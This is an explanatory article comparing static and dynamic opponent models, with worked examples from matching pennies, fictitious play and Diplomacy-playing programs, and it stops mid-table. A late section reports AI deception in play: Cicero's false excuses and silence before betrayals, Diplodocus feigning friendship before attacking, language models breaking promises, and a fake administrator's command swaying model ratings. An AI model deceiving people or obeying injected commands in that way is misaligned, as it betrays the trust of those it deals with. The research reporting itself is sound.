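# Static and Dynamic Opponent Models in Games and Negotiation

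## What an opponent model is and what can change in it

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an opponent model is an agent's working description of what another player wants, what kind of player it is, or what it will do next. The term comes from research on competitive games such as chess, but researchers also use it when the other party is a bargaining partner. An opponent model is static if its rule and parameters stay fixed once play begins, whatever the opponent does. It is dynamic if the opponent's observed behaviour changes the parameters or the agent's choice among several models.

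A player needs an opponent model because the value of its own move usually depends on moves it does not control. A seller who holds out for a higher price is guessing what the buyer will accept, and a commander who leaves a town lightly guarded is assuming that the neighbour won't attack yet. A player can hardly avoid having a model, since even a program that plans as if its rival will stand still is using one, though a bad one. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, count it as the model that needs the least computation. In the mid-2000s van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck, in *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games*, similarly argued that video game developers write the behaviour of computer-controlled enemies with some human player in mind, perhaps without noticing. The program therefore contains a model of that human, although no line of code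 describes it.

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent. Models differ in what they predict about that agent.

An opponent model may estimate what the opponent wants. In a negotiation, that means the highest price a buyer would pay, or which issue matters most to the buyer. In a game, it can be a destination. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) built a network for a contest on an 11-by-11 grid, where two agents, a learner and its rival, race for food and see only nearby cells. The network assigns each cell a probability of being the rival's destination, based on the rival's movements that the learner has seen.

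Other models estimate what kind of player the opponent is, with labels such as "aggressive" or "defensive", and the agent then picks a strategy it has prepared against that kind. Others predict the next move by giving a probability for each available action, which a planning program can use directly when it looks ahead. These estimates depend on one another. Albrecht and Stone point out that observed moves are hard to generalize to new situations without some idea of the preferences behind them. For example, a buyer who has seen a seller concede on delivery dates knows little about how the seller will negotiate on price without a guess about why the seller conceded.

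### A constant, a rule and a revised estimate

The ordinary use of "static" and "dynamic" does not distinguish between three cases. All three can arise when a player predicts whether Red, a rival who commands an army in a war game, will attack this turn.

The crudest opponent model is a constant, such as a rule that Red attacks on one turn in five, whether its army is huge or nearly gone. Real programs have used such constants. Van den Herik and his co-authors recall that chess programs of the 1970s had a "contempt factor", an allowance for the opponent's strength. The program took a draw against a stronger player even when it stood slightly better, and refused one against a weaker player even when it stood worse.

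A state-dependent rule predicts different actions in different game states. Goodman and Lucas give the example of expecting the rival, Red, to attack once it has a 3:1 advantage. The prediction changes as the armies move, but the 3:1 threshold isn't based on observing how Red plays. If Red actually waits for a 10:1 advantage, the rule will be wrong whenever the advantage is between 3:1 and 10:1, however many turns have been played, and the player using it will defend more than necessary. If Red attacks at 2:1, the player's defences will be too weak to deter it.

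The remaining possibility is to start from 3:1 and move the threshold whenever Red's behaviour contradicts it. Suppose Red's true threshold is 10:1.

| Turn | Red's odds | Constant | Fixed rule (3:1) | Revised threshold | What Red does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:1 | 20% | no attack | no attack (3:1) | holds |
| 2 | 4:1 | 20% | attack | attack (3:1) | holds |
| 3 | 6:1 | 20% | attack | attack (just above 4:1) | holds |
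| 4 | 5:1 | 20% | attack | no attack (just above 6:1) | holds |
| 5 | 12:1 | 20% | attack | attack (just above 6:1) | attacks |

The fixed rule fails on turns 2, 3 and 4. The revised threshold also fails on turns 2 and 3 but gets turn 4 right. After five turns, the evidence still only narrows Red's threshold to somewhere between 6:1 and 12:1. The revision changes only the number and still assumes that Red has a threshold. If Red held back on turn 3 because its supplies were low, the threshold was revised for the wrong reason. Albrecht and Stone list this as a general weakness of methods that adjust a model's parameters, which do not usually show the agent whether the model has the right form.

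A model is static, however elaborate, if its prediction for the current position would be the same even if the opponent had behaved differently earlier. Otherwise it is dynamic. The constant and the fixed rule are both static by this test.

The test also helps with neural networks, where "learning" can mean either training before a match or adapting during one. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes a network trained to play poker whose weights do not change during a match. It is still a dynamic model, because its inputs include a running record of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation, and its play shifts with that record. A network trained on a million human games but given only the current position would be a static model. A single program can also combine the two. Agent Madoff, a negotiator for the board game Diplomacy, keeps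 some scores fixed and updates others.

Whether the opponent changes is separate from whether the model changes. A stationary opponent chooses its moves the same way throughout. It may react to the position, as Red does, and it may randomise, but it does not change its habits in response to what it has seen. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls this a "static opponent", which is easy to confuse with a static model. Much of the work on dynamic models assumes a stationary opponent. Albrecht and Stone named changing behaviour as an open problem in 2017, but *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still analyses a fixed opponent strategy and leaves adaptive opponents to future work.

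### Where a model comes from

Before any revision can start, the agent needs something to revise. Goodman and Lucas sort opponent models by origin.

An opponent model can come from equilibrium reasoning, in which the agent assumes that its rival is perfectly rational and works out from the rules of the game alone how such a player would act. This requires no observations, but it can take a lot of computation. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker at about 10^161, compared with roughly 10^43 for chess. Programs therefore solve a simplified version of the game and apply the solution to the full game, with some loss.

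It takes less work to assume that the opponent thinks as we do. Classic chess search does this when it looks for the move that leaves the opponent's best reply least damaging and scores that reply with its own evaluation of the board. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that this is appropriate for perfect play. Where the scores are only approximations, the opponent may well have a different style, and the search will then choose moves based on replies the opponent doesn't make.

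The agent's designer can also write a heuristic, a rule of thumb used in place of an exact calculation. Goodman and Lucas wrote one for a simple war game, where they tested how much a wrong opponent model harms the play of planning programs. Their rule has an "Offence" number, the odds at which the player attacks; a "Defence" number, the odds it needs to stand its ground when attacked; and an order of priority among its possible actions. Such a rule runs fast, but writing it requires knowledge of the game, and it can represent only a narrow range of behaviour.

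Finally, an agent can learn its model during play. The oldest method, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and predicts the opponent's next move from the frequencies of its past moves. Learning during play is the only origin described so far that produces a dynamic model by itself, though it combines well with the others. The poker program in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) starts with an equilibrium strategy as its model of the opponent and shifts that model towards the observed frequencies as it plays more hands.

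Goodman and Lucas list two more options. An agent may model the opponent's model of the agent itself, and may extend this "I think that you think" reasoning to further levels. Or it may keep no separate description of the opponent, treat the opponent's moves as part of the environment, and learn which actions work well.

### Matching pennies

A small game, matching pennies, is enough to define the remaining terms. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails, at the same time. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The other player's result is the reverse, so the game is zero-sum.

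Let the rival show heads with probability p and the matcher with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q). The matcher's expected payoff is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch:

2[pq + (1−p)(1−q)] − 1 = (2p−1)(2q−1)

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff if the opponent model is correct. With a model of p = 0.7, the best response is to show heads every time (q = 1), for an expected payoff of 0.4 per round. If p is below one half, the best response is to show tails every time. The distance of p from one half affects the matcher's expected payoff but not its best response, so in this game a rough estimate on the correct side of one half works as well as an exact one.

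If q is ½, the second factor is zero, so the payoff is zero whatever the rival does. The rival can likewise make the payoff zero by setting p to ½. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing alone, so each is playing an equilibrium strategy. The resulting payoff, here zero, is the value of the game. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value on average against any opponent.

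A player who relies on this guarantee can win less than one who exploits an opponent's mistakes. The matcher who tosses a fair coin wins nothing on average, even against a rival who always shows heads. In poker, many of an opponent's mistakes lose it money even against an equilibrium strategy, but exploiting them can earn more. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of an opponent who always folds. Raising every hand against this opponent earns far more than any equilibrium strategy, which sometimes folds its own bad cards. *Student of Games* (2021) describes the guarantee as less meaningful outside two-player zero-sum games. Those other games include Diplomacy, which has seven players, and bargaining, where both sides can gain from a deal.

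Exploitability measures how much a player risks by leaving equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini define it as the value of the game minus the strategy's payoff against the worst possible opponent. For the matcher, the value is 0 and the worst opponent always shows the side the matcher shows less often, so exploitability is |2q−1|. Showing heads every time has an exploitability of 1, showing heads three times in four has 0.5, and tossing a fair coin has 0. Against the rival with p = 0.7, these strategies earn 0.4, 0.2 and 0 respectively, so each extra 0.1 of expected winnings raises exploitability by 0.25.

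### What revision buys and what it costs

Suppose the matcher relies on a static model of p = 0.7 and always shows heads, while the rival's true p is 0.4. The matcher loses an average of 0.2 per round, or 20 over a hundred rounds and 200 over a thousand, and the model never changes to correct the error. A static model requires no computation during play, and the rival cannot manipulate it through its updates because it has none. But a player who acts on it may still be perfectly predictable. A rival who notices the unbroken run of heads will show tails and win every round from then on.

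A dynamic matcher could keep a tally of the rival's choices, show whichever side is ahead, and toss a coin when the tally is level. Against the rival with p = 0.4, it would usually settle on tails before long and gain 0.2 per round, where the static player loses 0.2. But a small sample can point to the wrong side. A rival with p = 0.6 will show more tails than heads in about one in six runs of ten rounds. A matcher who follows the tally at that point has an expected loss of 0.2 instead of an expected gain of 0.2. After a hundred rounds, the chance that tails is ahead is below 2 per cent.

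More data does not help against a rival who knows how the tally works. Such a rival can alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. On odd rounds the tally is level, so the matcher tosses its coin, for an expected score of zero. On even rounds heads leads by one, so the matcher shows heads, and the rival shows tails and wins. The rival gains half a point per round on average. The matcher's estimate of p still settles on the correct value of one half, but the matcher wrongly assumes that each move is independent of the last.

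Poker researchers call a cruder version of this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. The opponent plays one way for a while to train the learner, then profits from what the learner now expects. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of a player who starts out extremely cautious and turns aggressive once the other side has begun to take advantage of the caution. Van den Herik and colleagues reported a related concern among game publishers of their day, who were reluctant to ship enemies that adapt for fear that they would pick up undesirable behaviour after release.

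Revising an opponent model can lower an agent's winnings even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Caen and colleagues tested their network in a six-card form of poker against twelve stationary opponents and compared its winnings with those of an equilibrium strategy on identical deals. The network did better against eight of the twelve, and its average gain across all twelve was 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) per hand. Most of that came from a gain of 0.821 against one wildly aggressive opponent. Against an equilibrium player, the network earned 0.05 less than equilibrium play would have. It did worst, at 0.171 less, against a moderately loose player who called too often, and Caen and colleagues suspect that it kept bluffing someone who rarely folds. They conclude that an accurate description of the opponent is not enough if the agent cannot turn it into the right counter-strategy.

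The estimate also has to contain something the player did not already know. In Petran and Edelkamp's foraging game, the agent with the goal-predicting network beat the agent without it when food was scarce and the rival was searching for it. The advantage disappeared when the rival's goal was to chase the learner, and on a map with so much food that both agents did well anyway. What benefit there was on that map remained when Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the predictions in the finished agent, so it came from steadier training, and little of it came from predicting the rival's goal during play.

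## Fixed and updated scores in a Diplomacy negotiator

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a great power of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. Every power starts with three units (armies and fleets), except Russia, which has four, and gains or loses units as it gains or loses centres. In each round, the players write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, including another player's. If two units try to enter the same province, the one with more support gets in, and if they have equal support, neither does. There are no dice. Since the powers start out nearly equal, a player who wants to break through usually needs a neighbour's help, so the players negotiate before they write their orders. *Measuring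 Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes these talks as private and not binding on later moves, which is why long-term trust can matter so much.

*Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes a program written for the 2017 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest for bargaining software. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part. An existing program, D-Brane, chose every entrant's moves and always carried out the deals its negotiator had made. A deal could commit a unit to a particular order or make a province a demilitarised zone, which the signatories would stay out of for that round. Agent Madoff decides on deals by adding up several scores. Some are fixed, some change with the board position, and one depends on how the other players have behaved.

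### Province values and strength

The agent first needs to know which provinces are worth having. It gives each supply centre 10 points and every other province 1 point, and then adds a share of the neighbours' points:

value = own points + 0.3 × (sum of the neighbours' points)

Vienna, for example, is a supply centre. Two of its neighbours, Budapest and Trieste, are also supply centres, and the other three (Bohemia, Galicia and Tyrolia) are not. The neighbours' points add up to 23, so Vienna's value is 10 + 0.3 × 23 = 16.9. Bohemia's neighbours' points also add up to 23, but Bohemia has only 1 point of its own, so its value is 7.9. The agent then divides every value by the highest on the map, which by this formula is Serbia's 25.3, since five of Serbia's six neighbours are supply centres. This gives Vienna 0.67, Bohemia 0.31 and Serbia 1.

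Agent Madoff computes these values once, before play begins, and uses them for the whole game. Serbia is worth 1 to Austria, which borders it, and also to England, whose units may never get near it. It is still worth 1 after a rival has surrounded it with armies. DumbBot, an older Diplomacy program that doesn't negotiate, uses a more detailed method based on who owns a province, how strong the owner is and how many units are competing for it.

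Tan calls the province values "static" and suggests replacing them with "a dynamic model which changes according to the game situation". That would probably make the agent play better, but the values would still depend only on the current state of the game. Serbia's value might fall when Turkish armies surrounded it, for example, but by the same amount whether Turkey had been a loyal ally or an enemy.

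The agent already has one such rule, its strength score, which it calculates from a player's number of supply centres:

strength = 0.5 × sin(π × (centres − 9) / 18) + 0.5

A power's strength is 0.07 with three centres, 0.25 with six, 0.5 with nine, 0.75 with twelve and 1 with eighteen. Tan wanted the agent to side with weak powers against strong ones, so that no power wins easily. Two powers with nine centres each have the same strength, even if one of them gained its centres by betraying everyone it dealt with.

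### How the agent guesses what a rival will accept

The province values describe only Agent Madoff's own preferences until the agent has to make an offer, when it also uses them to model the opponent. Tan's "order calculator" takes the agent's rules for judging incoming requests and applies them from the other player's position, assuming that player considers the same things.

Suppose the agent plays Austria and an Italian army is about to enter Trieste. The agent lists every other order the army could carry out and calculates how likely it would be to agree to each one if it were Italy. If any alternative scores higher than the attack, the agent proposes the best one. If none does, it asks a third power for support and usually offers a favour in return. It can use at most a third of its own units for such favours.

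This only works if Italy wants roughly what Austria would want in its place. Chess programs rely on a similar assumption, but in chess the two sides have exactly opposite aims, whereas England and Turkey have no reason to agree about the value of Serbia. Another entrant could easily have used different province values, and Agent Madoff's offers would then be systematically wrong. For instance, it might repeatedly offer provinces that are worthless under the other program's values. A human negotiator would notice the problem after a few refusals, but refusals don't change Agent Madoff's province values or the weights in its formula.

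The agent has a much better source for predicting the attack itself. D-Brane can return the moves that any power would make in the current position if nobody negotiated. Every entrant used D-Brane, so the agent can consult the same program that will choose Italy's moves, which a player in an ordinary game of Diplomacy can't do. The prediction can still be wrong if Italy has made a deal with another power, but the agent has little left to learn about Italy's tactical habits.

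### The hostility score

Agent Madoff keeps a "hostility" score for each of the other powers, starting at 0. The score rises by 5 when a power supports one of the agent's units and falls by 10 when it attacks the agent, so a high hostility score means that the power is friendly. Tan explains "attacks" as stealing provinces, so a failed attack may not count.

Before using the scores, the agent converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. If h is a power's score, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest scores on the list, then

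- for h below 0, the converted score is 0.5 × (h − h_min) / (−h_min);
- for h of 0 or more, it is 0.5 × h / h_max + 0.5.

The worst attacker gets 0, the most helpful power gets 1, and a power with no net record gets 0.5. (Until somebody has helped the agent, h_max is 0 and the second formula has no value, so the program must treat that case separately.)

To see what difference the score makes, suppose the agent is still playing Austria. Italy asks the Austrian army in Serbia to support an Italian move into Greece, which a Turkish army occupies. Italy has supported Austria twice, so its hostility score is +10. Russia has the highest score, +20, and Turkey, which has attacked twice, has the lowest, −20. Italy's converted score is 0.5 × 10/20 + 0.5 = 0.75, and Turkey's is 0. Italy has six supply centres and Turkey has nine. D-Brane had planned for the army in Serbia to hold its position, so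 Tan sets the army's "neediness", or how much Austria needs it for its own plans, at 0.5.

| What the agent considers | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's converted hostility score | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.150 |
| Italy's weakness (1 − strength) | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| How easily Austria can spare the army (1 − neediness) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Turkey's strength | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
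| Turkey's converted hostility score | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.525 |

The agent accepts any deal that scores above 0.8 and rejects any deal below 0.4. In between, it accepts with a probability equal to the score, so Italy has a 52.5 per cent chance of getting its support.

If Italy had attacked Austria twice instead of helping it, the total would be 0.375 and the agent would refuse. If Italy were Austria's best friend on the board, the total would be 0.575. Italy's past behaviour can therefore raise the chance of acceptance from zero to slightly better than even, but only when D-Brane has no other use for the army. If D-Brane had wanted the army to support another Austrian unit, its neediness would be 1 and the total would drop to 0.275. The agent would still refuse if Italy had a perfect record, because the total would rise to only 0.325.

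Italy could also improve its chances without being any friendlier. When a deal has several parts, the agent averages their scores, and it readily accepts a demilitarised zone in any province it wasn't planning to enter. If such a clause scores 1, adding one to the request raises the average from 0.525 to 0.76. Adding two raises it to 0.84, and the agent accepts automatically. A rival that discovered this could add such clauses to every request, and the agent's formula would not change in response.

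### What is wrong with the updating rule

The simplest problem is that old events count as much as new ones. A power that supports Austria five times and then attacks it scores 25 − 10 = +15, so it still looks like a friend. If the supports came in the first years of the game and the attack came last turn, Austria should probably be worried, but the score would be the same if the attack had come first and the power had been helpful ever since. Many opponent modelling methods avoid this with a forgetting rate, which reduces the weight of observations as they age.

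The conversion makes the problem worse. Suppose the power is Germany, which attacks Austria and takes a province, and no other power has more than +15. Before the attack, Germany's score of 25 is the highest, so it converts to 1. After the attack, Germany's score is 15, which is still the highest, so it converts to 1 again and the formula gives the same answers about Germany as before.

Something similar happens with the lowest score. If one power has attacked once and no other power has attacked, its score of −10 is the lowest and converts to 0. A second attack by that power leaves its converted score at 0. But if another power attacks four times instead, the lowest score becomes −40, and the first power's converted score rises to 0.375 even though its own behavior hasn't changed. The converted score roughly ranks the agent's friends and enemies, and it's a poor guide to whether any of them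 will attack next turn.

The rule also does not account for how many chances a player had to attack. Diplominator, a program that Tan reviews, has a measure called the enemy factor, which is the number of times a player has attacked divided by the number of chances it had to do so. If Italy could have attacked Austria in ten different rounds and did so once, while Germany had one chance and took it, Italy's enemy factor is 0.1 and Germany's is 1. Agent Madoff gives both of them −10. One chance is too little evidence to conclude that Germany always attacks, but dividing by chances still corrects a distortion, because without it a neighbour who shows restraint year after year scores no better than a distant power that never had the option.

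The competition's organisers also found that Agent Madoff favoured attacks on its friends, which they believed was an error. In the table above, Turkey's converted hostility score adds to the total. If Turkey had been Austria's best friend, with a converted score of 1, the total would have been 0.625 instead of 0.525, and the agent would have been more willing to help Italy attack Turkey.

The effect is larger when another player asks the agent to move one of its own units into an occupied province. The formula for that is

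0.3 × the occupier's converted hostility score + 0.7 × (0.8 if the new destination is better than the planned one, otherwise 0.2)

If the destination is better and the agent's worst enemy holds it, the total is 0.56, and the agent agrees a little more than half the time. If its best friend holds it, the total is 0.86, and the agent always agrees. An empty province scores 0.8, so the agent prefers invading a friend's province to entering an empty one. The name "hostility" may well have caused this mistake, since the plus sign in both formulas would be correct if a high value meant that a power was hostile. Because the order calculator uses the same rules to predict rivals, the agent also expects them to favor attacking their friends.

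### The competitions of 2017 and 2018

None of the 2017 entrants did significantly better than D-Brane playing without negotiation, so the organisers ranked the agents by how many of their proposals the others had accepted. Frigate, by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita, had 372, and Agent Madoff had 170. The *BANDANA* site, run by the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, lists them first and second among four agents. This is some evidence that the order calculator could find deals other programs would accept, but not that the deals were worth making, since a harmless proposal counted as much as one that won a supply centre.

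The most encouraging result came the following year from a much simpler agent, CoalitionBot, which treated anyone who accepted its first deal as an ally for the whole game. When it played with copies of itself, the copies held 5.53 supply centres on average and the other players held 3.96. These averages add up to the 34 centres on the board if there were four copies and three others. An equal share would be 4.86 centres, so each copy gained about two thirds of a centre from the alliance.

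CoalitionBot is an ideal partner for a copy of itself because both accept the deal and remain loyal. It did not come first in the round that mixed different entrants, and IIIA-CSIC records that the 2018 challenge had no winner.

The organisers found that powers that cooperated could reach 14.04 centres, compared with 9.71 otherwise, so they did not conclude that negotiation is useless in Diplomacy. The lower figure is two sevenths of the 34 centres on the board, which is what two average players would hold between them. If both figures are totals for two players, successful cooperation gains the pair more than four centres, far more than any entrant gained.

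They blamed bugs and the agents' failure to plan ahead. Agent Madoff fits the second explanation well. It gives every proposal about a later round a score of 0, on the grounds that the future is unpredictable and there's no reason to commit to it. But the main benefit of an alliance comes in later rounds. A player who leaves a border undefended this spring gains by having the freed units elsewhere next year, and an agent that evaluates one round at a time cannot account for that gain. CoalitionBot didn't calculate the gain either, but its rule made it behave as though the gain existed.

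These competitions can't isolate the effect of using a dynamic model instead of a static one. The main reason is that they compared whole agents, which also differed in their proposals, acceptance rules and bugs. In addition, CoalitionBot, one of the simpler agents, has a minimally dynamic model itself. It treats a player differently depending on whether that player accepted its first deal, and then stops learning. Measuring what the hostility score contributed would require entering Agent Madoff twice against the same opponents, once as Tan wrote it and once with every hostility score frozen at the start. This could still be done, as the download page of IIIA-CSIC's *BANDANA* offers all the agents from the 2017, 2018 and 2019 leagues.

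Even that experiment might understate the value of updating. The hardest thing to predict in Diplomacy is whether an ally will keep its word. Here, D-Brane automatically kept every agent's promises, so there were no betrayals to predict. This rule also changed what support meant. In an ordinary game, delivering promised support shows some reliability, but in the competition that support was certain to arrive. When Agent Madoff added 5 points for it, the agent was therefore often rewarding a rival for agreeing to a deal, perhaps one in which the rival gave up nothing.

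### DipBlue and the possibility of betrayal

An earlier program had to deal with partners who could break their promises. Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, in *DipBlue* (2015), presented a Diplomacy player that offers peace to everyone at the start and then proposes alliances against whichever power is strongest. It keeps a trust score for each opponent, beginning at 1, and calculates a second number from it:

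friction = 1 / trust

In DipBlue, an opponent with a trust score of 2 has a friction of 0.5, and one with a trust score of 0.5 has a friction of 2. Attacks and broken agreements lower trust. Trust rises when an opponent keeps an agreement or is close enough to attack but doesn't. Diplominator's enemy factor also gives some credit for restraint, but Agent Madoff's hostility score does not.

The size of each change depends on how much the program already trusts the opponent. An attack by a trusted ally lowers its score more than the same attack by a known enemy. Ferreira and colleagues chose this because alliances in Diplomacy can end without warning, and they wanted the program to react quickly when one did. They don't say how large the changes are. In Agent Madoff, by contrast, an attack lowers the score by 10 points whoever makes it, and an ally's first betrayal may make no difference after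 the conversion.

DipBlue is more willing to carry out requests from players it trusts and less willing to attack them. When friction with a partner passes a threshold, it ends the peace. It can also betray its allies, because a deal that looked good when DipBlue made it loses value if trust later falls.

Ferreira and colleagues tested several versions of the program in sets of 70 games and recorded each version's average finishing position, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Seven equal players would each average 4. Against six copies of DumbBot, a version without negotiation or trust averaged 4.3, and the full DipBlue averaged 4.63. The full version had nobody to negotiate with in these games, but it still adjusted its trust scores after attacks.

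Updating the scores appeared to make DipBlue worse. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that it became more aggressive towards neighbours that had attacked it. Across their games, players did better when their enemies were further away, so fighting neighbours was probably a bad idea. Moreover, DumbBot doesn't negotiate or retaliate for past attacks. It attacks provinces that it rates as valuable, but DipBlue treated those attacks as information about the relationship between the two players.

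The difference may also be luck. If finishing positions are spread fairly evenly from first to seventh, their standard deviation is 2. With 70 games in each set, the standard error of the difference between two averages is then about 0.34, and the observed difference is 0.33. Two equally good programs would often differ by that much.

The trust score had a larger effect when DipBlue had a partner to betray. Ferreira and colleagues paired DipBlue with Naive, a version that makes deals but doesn't notice when its partner breaks them, and filled the other five places with DumbBots. DipBlue got its best result of all the test set-ups, while Naive did worse than the version that never negotiated. When two full DipBlues played together, each could detect the other's betrayals, and both did better than the version without negotiation but worse than DipBlue had done with Naive.

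This supports the view that updating limits the damage from betrayal, but DipBlue can both detect and commit betrayal, while Naive can do neither. Some of DipBlue's advantage must come from betraying Naive. A version that could detect betrayal but always kept its own promises would separate the two effects, but no such version was tested.

### Later Diplomacy players

Kawata and Fujita, who had earlier come first with Frigate, won the Diplomacy Challenge outright in 2019. By then research was moving away from hand-written scores. DeepMind built agents that break agreements and others that punish those who do. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a planning program and played the full game, including free conversation, at a human level.

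Cicero's opponents were people, who revise their opinions of other players without being programmed to. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop the program. Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans, because each lie in Diplomacy makes the other player less likely to trust the next message. When it was about to betray someone, it usually stopped writing to them, because a filter rejected honest messages that would have revealed the plan and no others were available. After making a move that an ally would dislike, Cicero often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time. Players tended to forgive this, and Zijlstra says the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't keep using it on the same person.

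Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the game without conversation. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early, which players normally treat as an act of war. Then it built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that needed no support, which looked like an offer to work together. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Agent Madoff's rule would also have rated Italy as friendly at the moment it attacked, because an invasion and four supports come to −10 + 20 = +10.

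General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text and lets each model rate its relationship with every other power, from −2 for an enemy to +2 for an ally. The model updates these ratings after each round of negotiation. They resemble Agent Madoff's hostility scores, but no formula calculates them from the other player's actions.

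The ratings partly tracked each model's position on the board. For all but one of the models, the more supply centres a model held, the worse it rated its relations with everyone else. That could be a sensible reaction, since other players tend to turn on a leader, but it makes a falling rating weak evidence that the model has noticed a change in anyone's behaviour.

Talk alone could also change the ratings. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, then had various models play Turkey and try to change this in a single round of negotiation. Mistral-Small, a small open model, played all the other powers. Lies improved a rating in 11 per cent of attempts, and a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey improved one in 31 per cent. Agent Madoff was immune to such messages because only moves on the board could change its scores.

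Believing what other players say is risky because they often break their promises. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each and used another language model to judge whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent. The judges agreed only moderately well, so these figures are rough, but the differences between types of promise are large. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about 10 per cent of its promises to stay neutral and 66 per cent of its promises to support another player's unit. The other three models also broke support promises far more often than neutrality promises. A player relying on a single trust score, which averages these together, would be too suspicious of neutrality promises and would still send armies into battles where the promised support never came.

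*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hypothesizes that as language models are trained by trial and error, their messages increasingly analyze opponents' incentives. For the models of 2025 without such training, more information about opponents was sometimes a hindrance. When Duffy and colleagues removed the record of all players' earlier orders from the prompt given to Devstral-Small, another small model, a larger share of its orders succeeded. Orders from previous rounds had tended to influence the model. The experiment measured only whether orders succeeded, and a player without that record might still choose worse orders or trust the wrong neighbour.

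## Counting a rival's moves and forgetting old ones

Agent Madoff's hostility score gives an attack in the opening year the same weight as one on the previous turn. Fictitious play also weights all of a rival's past moves equally. The player counts how often the rival has chosen each action and divides by the number of rounds to estimate the probability of each action in the next round. It then plays a best response to those probabilities. In matching pennies, a matcher who has seen 35 heads in 50 rounds estimates the chance of heads at 0.7, so it shows heads.

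The rule assumes that the rival is stationary and that each move is independent of the last. If so, a move from round 1 is as informative as one from round 50, and there is no reason to discard any moves.

George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to compute equilibria. The name comes from the idea that players would run the game in their heads. When both players use the rule, each wrongly models the other as stationary. In matching pennies they show the same side in longer and longer runs, and anyone who kept the same tallies could predict almost every move. Even so, Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the players' overall frequencies approach equilibrium. Her result concerns averages and doesn't protect a player against a rival who has worked out the rule.

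The approach can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the amount players could still gain by responding to each other's frequencies shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, so quadrupling the rounds would halve it. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a 10-by-10 game in which this gain shrinks no faster than the cube root of 1/t, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends this to games where the gain shrinks like any power of 1/t, however small. In some zero-sum games with many equilibria, the frequencies never settle on one of them, according to *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026).

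### Shorter memories

An agent in the middle of a match has a more pressing problem, which is that the rival may change. Take a rival who shows heads 70 per cent of the time for 50 rounds and 30 per cent of the time after that. After k rounds of the new habit, the full count expects heads with probability

(35 + 0.3k) / (50 + k)

This reaches one half when k = 50. Until then the matcher will usually keep showing heads, and will lose about 20 points over the 50 rounds, whereas showing tails would have won 20. The delay depends on how long the old habit lasted. If the rival had switched after 500 rounds, the delay would have been 500 rounds.

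The simplest remedy is a window, which counts only the last n moves. Using one means assuming that the rival's habit has stayed the same for n moves and that older moves are useless. With a window of 10, each new round replaces a move from the old habit with one from the new, so the expected estimate falls by 0.04 per round, from 0.7 to 0.5 in 5 rounds.

A running estimate fades old moves out gradually. If e is the current estimate and x is the latest move (1 for heads, 0 for tails), then

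new estimate = e + a(x − e)

where a is the forgetting rate. With a = 0.1 and e = 0.7, a head raises the estimate to 0.73 and a tail lowers it to 0.63. The latest move has a weight of 10 per cent, the one before it 9 per cent, the one before that 8.1 per cent, and so on. This suits a rival whose habits drift, so that older moves are less relevant but never quite irrelevant. The program has to store only one number.

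After k rounds of the new habit, the expected running estimate is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9^k. It drops below one half in the seventh round, from 0.513 to 0.491. The full count uses the same update rule, but with a = 1/t in round t, so by round 51 a single move can shift it by at most 2 percentage points.

### Noise and lag

A matcher with a short memory will sometimes pick the wrong side even when the rival hasn't changed. If the rival keeps playing heads 70 per cent of the time, tails will outnumber heads in 4.7 per cent of 10-round windows. Another 10.3 per cent will be tied, and a matcher who breaks ties with a coin toss will pick the wrong side in half of them. In total, the matcher shows tails in about 9.9 per cent of rounds.

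| Memory | Rounds to reach one half after the switch | Wrong picks against a steady 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Last move only | 1 | 30% |
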